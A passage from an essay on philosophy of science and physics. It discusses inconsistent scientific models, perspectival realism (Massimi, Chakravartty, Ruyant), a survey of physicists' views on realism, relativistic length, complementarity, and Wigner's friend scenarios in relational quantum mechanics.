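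Suppose that the pond is 5.2 metres deep, Ann believes it is exactly 5.0 and Ben believes it is exactly 5.4. If they follow the advice to stand by their own reasoning, each remains wrong by 0.2 metres. If they follow the advice to split their credence equally between 5.0 and 5.4, neither gives any credence to the true depth. Taking the average would give them the right depth, but only because their errors happen to be equal and opposite. They would do better to ask how accurate their measurements were. Once they replace the exact figures with ranges, they may find that neither has to concede anything.

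The steadfast advice helps science by keeping two roughly right models available for others to test, but it leaves each scientist believing something false. The conciliatory advice protects scientists from overconfidence but doesn't help them decide which parts of the two models to keep.

Averaging the models themselves can be worse than choosing either one. Drude's theory of metals contains two errors of about a factor of 100 that nearly cancel, whereas Sommerfeld's theory gets both quantities nearly right. A physicist who averaged the two theories would make the electrons' heat capacity about 50 times too large and their average squared speed about half what it should be. The predicted ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity would then be about 25 times too large, which is much less accurate than either original theory's prediction. Nobody had proposed or tested this third theory. There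 is no model halfway between the continuum and particle models of water.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Scientists sometimes agree on a claim but disagree about what justifies it. In 2019, Massimi called this "agreeing whilst perspectivally disagreeing". Her example is the discovery, between about 1897 and 1906, that electric charge comes in units of a fixed size.

Three groups had different reasons for believing in a basic unit of electric charge. Thomson followed Michael Faraday and Maxwell in explaining electricity by a field, and he wrote in 1891 that his tubes of electric force really existed. Chemists drew on Theodor von Grotthuss's 1806 model of water molecules linked in a chain between two electrodes. George Stoney and Hermann von Helmholtz inferred that electricity itself comes in atoms from the fixed amounts of it needed to break up compounds. Planck's evidence came from the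 radiation inside a heated cavity.

The results of the first two groups conflicted until physicists compared them. Thomson found that the particles in cathode rays had about 1,700 times as much charge for their mass as hydrogen ions in a solution, so either their charge was much larger or their mass was much smaller. In 1899 John Townsend studied how ions spread through a gas and worked out the total charge that a cubic centimetre of gas would have if every molecule carried one ion's charge. Experiments on solutions gave almost the same total for hydrogen ions. The number of molecules is the same in both cases, so the charges on the ions had to be equal, even though nobody yet knew that number accurately. This result and other measurements of the charge persuaded Thomson that the particles were much lighter than any atom.

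Thomson's value for the unit of charge was still well above Planck's, but later measurements by Ernest Rutherford, Robert Millikan and others were close to Planck's. By then physicists could agree that there was a unit of charge and how large it was, without agreeing about tubes of force.

Massimi sets two conditions for such agreement. It must not be due to luck, and it must not depend on a master perspective that contains all the others. The first is clearly met, because different methods gave numbers that agreed. The second is harder to assess. The three groups did not share a theory of what charge is, but Townsend could compare gases with solutions only because physicists and chemists both accepted that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules.

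Massimi's account does little to solve the problem of inconsistent models. Thomson and Planck both knew a single claim about the size of a charge, and their incompatible beliefs were about other things. Massimi also describes disagreements over the claims themselves. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George Fitzgerald kept the ether and proposed that moving bodies contract. Einstein started from different principles and concluded that there was no such ether. Massimi concludes that in cases like this, one claim typically turns out to be true and the other false.

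Some disagreements are about how to classify things. Jacoby, in *Hunt for reality*, suggests treating certain historical disputes between scientists this way. A familiar example is astronomers' 2006 decision that Pluto is not a planet. Nobody had found a mistake in the measurements. People on both sides could agree about Pluto's size and orbit, so whatever they knew about it before the vote, they still knew afterwards.

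### How much of science to believe

Chakravartty thinks that reasonable people can also differ about how much of a successful theory to believe. He traces this to what he calls stances, the values and policies that guide how people form beliefs. According to the Middlebury notes on his 2017 book, a person's stance determines how they balance wanting a claim to be testable by experience against wanting it to explain a lot. The more a claim explains about things nobody can observe, the greater the risk of believing something false. A cautious person may believe only what physicists have measured, while a bolder one believes in the particles that explain the measurements. Chakravartty holds that both can be rational, a view known as stance voluntarism.

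Suppose two people agree that a theory is 70 per cent likely to be true. One thinks believing a falsehood is as bad as believing a truth is good, so she believes whatever is more likely than not, including the theory. The other thinks believing a falsehood is four times as bad as believing a truth is good, so he believes only what is more than 80 per cent likely, and he suspends judgement about the theory. They agree about the evidence but weigh gaining truths against avoiding falsehoods differently, and it is hard to see why either should change their mind.

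But neither of these two people would believe the theory is false, because both think it is probably true. The Middlebury notes attribute a stronger claim to Chakravartty, that people with different stances can be justified in beliefs that contradict each other. To reach contradictory beliefs, they would normally have to disagree about what the evidence makes likely, as the two doctors do, and Christensen's argument about the painful treatment then applies. Chakravartty could say that no neutral standard exists for comparing their stances, but that would show only that both are reasonable, and at most one of two people with contradictory beliefs has knowledge.

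When two models are inconsistent, he says scientists can rely on a deeper theory if it explains away the conflict, and should drop one model if the other has better support. If the models are equally good and nothing explains the conflict, he recommends suspending belief.

### What physicists think of conflicting theories

Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber, in *Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism*, asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about such matters in 2021. They wrote to 2,645 addresses taken from three physics journals, asked colleagues to pass on the survey, and recruited philosophers through two mailing lists. Participants rated each of 30 statements by moving a slider, where 0 meant that the statement seemed entirely wrong to them and 100 that it seemed exactly right. These are the average positions for six of them:

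| Statement, shortened | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
|---|---|---|
| Having conflicting theories of the same phenomena is valuable for physics. | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| Theories and models represent the world from limited points of view. | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| If a classical and a quantum model both explain something, neither is closer to the truth. | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| Electrons exist independently of our theories. | 78.0 | 68.6 |
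| General relativity is a true theory. | 70.5 | 63.0 |
| Newtonian mechanics is a true theory. | 62.5 | 44.0 |

Physicists strongly approve of having conflicting theories, but this doesn't mean they think all of them are true. As Henne and colleagues point out, someone who believes there is one true description may value rival theories as the best way to find it. The statement about classical and quantum models comes closer to the idea that incompatible theories can be equally good knowledge, and on average physicists slightly disagreed with the statement.

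Answers varied widely around this average. Henne and colleagues sorted the physicists into five groups by the similarity of their answers. In one group of 101, whom they call standard scientific realists, the average for the statement about classical and quantum models was 22.2. In another group of 79, whom they call pluralist-perspectival realists, it was 60.6. The second group was almost as sure as the first that electrons exist independently of theories (89.4 against 95.3), but much readier to agree that theories represent the world from limited points of view (77.5 against 46.8). Henne and colleagues compare the second group's position to Massimi's. About one in five of these physicists therefore seems to combine realism about electrons with some sympathy for incompatible models.

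It is hard to tell how much sympathy the responses show, because the statements are ambiguous. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera note in *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) that a standard realist could also accept the statement about limited points of view. A physicist might agree with it merely because every model leaves something out. The respondents had also volunteered, so they may not be typical.

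The answers about Newton and Einstein raise the same difficulty. The average physicist leans towards calling both theories true, although they make different predictions. Henne and colleagues suggest that physicists may regard Newton's theory as an approximation to general relativity. The two theories differ by about a hundredth of a degree per century on the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, so they cannot both be exactly right, but a physicist who allows that much error can accept both predictions.

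## Observer-relative facts in relativity and quantum physics

Physicists can accept both Newton's and Einstein's predictions for Mercury only by allowing for a small error, but in Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), two people can give conflicting answers to one question and both be exactly right. For example, someone standing beside a rod on the ground measures it as 10 metres long. A traveller flying along it at 0.6 times the speed of light measures it as 8 metres long, and each can calculate the other's answer.

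### One rod and two lengths

To measure a moving rod, people have to note where both its ends are at the same moment, and observers who move relative to each other disagree about which events happen at the same moment. If the person on the ground gives an event the position x and the time t, the traveller gives it

x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here v is the traveller's speed, c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which is 1.25 at this speed.

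Suppose the traveller carries a long ruler and marks on it where the rod's two ends are, both at the same moment by the traveller's clocks. By the clocks on the ground, the mark at the far end comes 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the other. The ruler moves forward 3.6 metres in that time, which leaves 6.4 metres between the marks. For the person on the ground, the moving ruler has also shrunk to 0.8 of its length, so those 6.4 metres contain 8 of its metre divisions. Both people therefore expect the traveller to read 8 metres.

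Light covers 6 metres in 20 nanoseconds, so both people can express the time between the marks as a distance:

| | On the ground | For the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the marks (m) | 10 | 8 |
| Time between the marks, as a distance (m) | 6 | 0 |
| Distance squared minus time squared | 64 | 64 |

The number in the last row is the same for every observer. Hermann Minkowski used this quantity in 1908 to describe space and time as a single spacetime, which each observer divides into space and time differently.

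Length is therefore a relation between a rod and a frame of reference, and "the rod is 8 metres long in the traveller's frame" is true for everyone. The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024), in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism*, points out that physicists need both a chosen frame to predict what a particular observer will measure and Minkowski's spacetime to show how all the observers' measurements are related.

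### Why complementarity allows no such translation

Suppose physicists fire electrons, one at a time, at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron leaves a single spot on a detector behind the barrier, as a particle would. After thousands of electrons, the spots form bright and dark stripes, as waves from two slits would. If the physicists record which slit each electron goes through, the stripes disappear.

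Niels Bohr called the wave and particle descriptions complementary and held that each applies only to its own experimental arrangement. No single arrangement shows which slit every electron used and also produces clear interference stripes, so a physicist never has to apply both descriptions to the same experiment.

Intermediate arrangements exist, and in 1996 Berthold-Georg Englert proved how the two kinds of information limit each other:

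D² + V² ≤ 1

V is the contrast of the stripes, from 0 to 1. D measures how well someone could guess which slit the particle went through, and equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the best guess is right. If a physicist could guess correctly 80 per cent of the time, D is 0.6 and the contrast can be at most 0.8.

Unlike the equations for the rod, this formula does not convert one description into the other. Suppose half the electrons go through each slit. That proportion does not determine where the bright stripes would have been, because delaying the wave at one slit by half a wavelength swaps the bright and dark stripes without changing the proportion. Physicists can calculate the results of either arrangement from the electron's quantum state, but they disagree about what that state implies about the electron itself.

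Physicists also cannot generally suppose that particles carry a list of results, one for every possible measurement, and that each experiment reveals part of it. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved this in 1967, and David Mermin later found a very short proof. It uses nine measurements on a pair of particles, arranged in a three-by-three square, and each result is +1 or −1. Quantum theory predicts that the results in every row multiply to +1, as do those in the first two columns, but that those in the last column multiply to −1. No list of nine results can satisfy these predictions, because the product of all nine would be +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column. Particles could carry results for every measurement only if some of those results depended on which other measurements the physicists made at the same time.

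### Wigner and his friend

Bohr's answer concerns experiments that exclude each other. In 1961 Eugene Wigner described a case in which two observers give conflicting descriptions of a single experiment:

1. A friend of Wigner's, in a sealed laboratory, measures the spin of a particle that is equally likely to be "up" or "down". She sees one definite result, say "up".
2. Wigner, outside, applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including his friend. The equation that governs undisturbed systems never selects one result. For Wigner, the laboratory is in a superposition, a combination of "up, and the friend saw up" with "down, and the friend saw down".
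3. Wigner opens the door and asks. He hears "up" or "down", with equal probability.

After the friend's measurement but before Wigner asks about it, the friend has a result and Wigner's description doesn't include one. *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) notes that the two descriptions never lead to conflicting predictions if Wigner only opens the door. This can make it seem that Wigner simply doesn't know the result, like someone who hasn't yet looked at a tossed coin.

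Adlam explains why Wigner's ignorance of the friend's result can't account for the superposition. Quantum theory allows, in principle, a measurement on the whole sealed laboratory that always gives "yes" if the laboratory is in the superposition. If the laboratory contained a definite result that Wigner merely didn't know, the measurement would give "yes" only half the time. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, add David Deutsch's point that the friend could send out a note stating that she had seen a definite result, without stating which. The note would not disturb the superposition, so Wigner could read it and still get "yes" every time.

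### What the theorems assume and rule out

Since 2018 physicists have turned this puzzle into theorems. The easiest to follow is a one-friend version of a theorem that Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved in 2020. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026) describes this version.

Charlie works in a sealed laboratory that Alice controls, and Bob is far away. In each run, Charlie and Bob each receive one of two entangled particles, whose results are linked however far apart they are. Charlie measures his particle. Alice then either asks Charlie for the result and adopts it as her own, or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory, and measures the particle herself in another way. Bob chooses between two measurements, 1 and 2. Every result is either plus or minus. For the best choice of measurements,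 quantum theory predicts that each of these statements will hold in about 85 per cent of the relevant runs:

- When Alice asks Charlie, Bob's result differs from Charlie's if Bob chose measurement 1, and matches it if he chose measurement 2.
- When Alice reverses the laboratory, Bob's result differs from hers, whichever measurement he chose.

Assume that Charlie's result is a fact for everyone, even in runs where Alice later erases it. Assume also that Alice's and Bob's free choices have no connection with events that a signal sent at the time of the choice could not reach. Then Bob's results must be related to Charlie's in the same way whether or not Alice reverses the laboratory.

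In the runs where she does, Bob's result under measurement 1 differs from Alice's 85 per cent of the time and from Charlie's 85 per cent of the time, so Alice's and Charlie's results match at least 70 per cent of the time. Under measurement 2, Bob's result differs from Alice's 85 per cent of the time but matches Charlie's 85 per cent of the time, so Alice's and Charlie's results differ at least 70 per cent of the time. How often Alice's and Charlie's results match would therefore depend on Bob's distant choice, which contradicts the assumptions. The same contradiction arises whenever the predicted pattern holds in more than 75 per cent of runs.

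Bell's 1964 theorem requires a stronger premise, for example that every measurement has a predetermined result even if nobody performs it. Here, only results that somebody actually saw have to exist. In 2018, Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner derived a contradiction from different assumptions: that observers can rely on quantum predictions that are certain, even about other observers, that they can accept each other's conclusions, and that every measurement has a single result.

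None of these theorems proves that facts are relative to observers. They show that something has to go, and physicists choose differently:

- In collapse theories, quantum theory in its usual form stops applying before it reaches a laboratory with a person in it.
- In Bohmian mechanics, distant choices do affect events.
- In the many-worlds interpretation, Charlie sees both results, each in its own branch of reality.
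- In relational quantum mechanics, Charlie's result is a fact relative to Charlie.

*Adlam's Frame* (2026) describes another way out. Adlam proposes that observers as isolated as Charlie and Alice share no frame of reference, and that quantum theory does not apply to comparisons between quantities defined in unrelated frames. Charlie's and Alice's results could then be facts for everyone.

### What laboratory tests have shown

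Nobody can reverse the quantum evolution of a person, so in experiments published in 2019 and 2020, physicists used photons in place of the human friends. They got the results quantum theory predicts, but anyone who wants to keep all the assumptions can answer that a photon is not an observer.

Laux and Cavalcanti used an IBM quantum computer to make the friend slightly more like an observer. They programmed four simple "agents" as circuits that could run backwards. The simplest stored a measurement result and set another quantum bit to match it. The most elaborate used the result to decide how much to bet on a later measurement. The predicted pattern held, on average, in about 81 per cent of runs with the simplest agent and 79 per cent with the betting agent. Both figures are above the 75 per cent limit but below the ideal 85. Ordinary hardware noise could explain why the more elaborate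 circuits did worse, though the data do not rule out an additional effect of the agent's complexity.

The experiment put Alice and Bob on the same chip, but a strict test would need them about 1.8 kilometres apart. The chip also generated their choices, which were supposed to be free. More importantly, the friend was a handful of quantum bits, and few people would say that these observed anything. Howard Wiseman and colleagues have proposed a test in which the friend would be a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer, but present quantum computers are nowhere near powerful enough. The tests so far confirm quantum theory for very small systems in this arrangement but leave open whether a person's observations could be relative.

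### Facts relative to a system

Relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996, holds that a physical quantity has a value only relative to another system that interacts with it. Any physical system, even an atom, can be the observer. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) explains that an interaction can give a quantity a definite value for the systems involved but not for others. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, when the friend measures a particle, its spin gets a value relative to her. The spin gets a value relative to Wigner only when he interacts with her or the particle. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, Rovelli (2024) concludes that whether a fact obtains may have no absolute meaning.

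This treats "up" much as relativity treats "8 metres". But while the traveller can calculate the rod's length for the person on the ground, Wigner cannot calculate what his friend saw, because his description gives only a probability of one-half for each result. In *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* (2025), Ruyant adds that Wigner and his friend differ about whether the spin has a definite value at all, not about which value it has.

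Adlam distinguishes two versions of the view that physical facts depend on perspective. According to strong physical perspectivalism, all facts about physical reality are relative to some perspective. According to the moderate version, this is true only of facts about things an observer could directly experience, and there may be more abstract facts that are not relative to anything. The rod fits the moderate version, because its two lengths depend on the frame but the number 64 does not.

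Adlam thinks Wigner's friend fits it too. The puzzle arises only if quantum theory correctly predicts what both Wigner and his friend observe. That is a claim about how two perspectives are related, so it belongs to neither. She also argues that people who hold the strong view cannot consistently admit that some features of reality lie beyond their own perspective, because that admission could not be relative to any perspective.

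### Evidence that observers share

The strong view also threatens the evidence for quantum theory, as Adlam argued in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?* (2022). Suppose the friend sees "up", and Wigner later asks her what she saw and also measures the particle himself. Quantum theory guarantees that Wigner's two findings agree, so if he finds "down", he will also hear her say "down". But the theory does not guarantee that he hears what she actually saw, because relative to him she had no definite result until he asked.

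So the friend may remember saying "up" while Wigner remembers hearing "down". Further questions would not help, since each is another measurement whose result will agree with Wigner's earlier ones. Jacques Pienaar calls this a picture of "island universes". Most of what any physicist knows about quantum theory comes from other people's experiments. If their reports don't convey what they observed, the physicist has evidence only about her own experience. Adlam concludes that the strong view undermines itself, because people who accepted it would lose most of their reason to believe the theory it is meant to interpret.

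Zwirn (2026), in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, accepts that each observer's facts are isolated from those of other observers. He calls his position convivial solipsism and holds that science only has to organise each observer's own experience. He treats reports as evidence in the same way as instrument readings, and holds that no observer ever encounters a disagreement. The position may well be consistent, but it implies that Wigner's and his friend's observations are not partial knowledge of one reality.

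Zwirn quotes Rovelli's reply that single results are relative but regularities are not, so an observer who discovers a regularity can tell others about it. Zwirn objects that the others would still have to hear about it, and that what they hear is just as relative. The objection seems right if nothing connects the perspectives.

In *Information is Physical* (2022), Adlam and Rovelli added such a connection, called cross-perspective links. The friend's body and notebook carry a physical record of what she saw, and if Wigner measures that record before anything destroys it, he finds the same result she did. This makes reports trustworthy, but it also makes her seeing "up" an event that is not relative to anyone, although quantum states remain relative. *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025) discusses Rovelli's weaker version, in which even the match between the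 two results holds only relative to some system. That version is compatible with the strong view, but it doesn't assure Wigner of what his friend saw from her own perspective.

The philosopher Riedel showed that assuming reports are trustworthy also brings the theorem back. Suppose it is a fact for everyone that Charlie's result *relative to Charlie* is plus, and that Alice hears it correctly when she asks. The argument about the 70 per cent then works as before, with "Charlie's result relative to Charlie" in place of "Charlie's result". People who want both universal quantum theory and trustworthy reports therefore have to drop another assumption or make facts relative at every level. Zwirn reports that Adlam herself turned to influences that run backwards in time.

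Richard Healey and Peter Evans make facts relative to whole communities instead of individuals. Interactions spread information so quickly among people and objects of ordinary size that everyone on Earth effectively shares one perspective. Adlam answers that their proposal works only if the spread of information is a fact that does not depend on any member's perspective. She seems to be right, and the replies that preserve shared evidence all lead to the moderate view.

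### Concrete and abstract perspectives

Ruyant argues that modern physics and the perspectival realism of Giere and Massimi involve different kinds of perspective, so the physics does not by itself support their view. A concrete perspective, such as the traveller's frame or the friend's laboratory, belongs to a particular observer, system or situation at a particular place and time. An abstract perspective, such as a conceptual scheme or a type of instrument, is one that many people can share in many places. Giere and Massimi write about abstract perspectives.

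Ruyant illustrates concrete perspectives with a restaurant table, where a fork is on the left of the plate for one diner and on the right for the person opposite. He calls this a harmless contradiction, because it disappears once each diner adds "for me". Each can also work out what the other sees, or change seats, without becoming a different person. Ruyant calls this accessibility and thinks it separates perspectivists from relativists, who deny that people can move between perspectives so freely.

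The relative facts about the fork and the rod follow from facts that hold for everyone, but in relational quantum mechanics, relative facts are as basic as any others. Ruyant thinks such a view can be stable when the perspectives are concrete. Wigner and his friend can at least calculate probabilities for each other's observations, because both use quantum theory and neither treats it as true only from one perspective.

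If theories were themselves true only within conceptual schemes, people would need something else to connect the schemes, and it would have to either hold for everyone or depend on a further scheme. Ruyant concludes that perspectivism about conceptual schemes tends to collapse into ordinary realism or into relativism. He places Massimi on the realist side because she denies that there are perspectival facts. He adds that a person can consistently hold either kind of perspectivism without the other.

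Relativity gives perspectival realists a clear case in which people know one reality from several perspectives, none of them privileged. It also supports Rueger's idea that a property which seems to belong to a thing alone may be a relation. But the conflict over the rod disappears because physicists have equations that connect the frames, as they do for the two models of flow between plates. Not every pair of conflicting models has such equations.

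Quantum theory offers less help. If relational quantum mechanics is right, it gives some support to Putnam's doubt that any description is the world's own. But Wigner and his friend are two observers using one theory, whereas a single physicist can apply both models of water to the same glass. Changing the observer does not reconcile those models, because the speck of dust in the water jitters for every observer.
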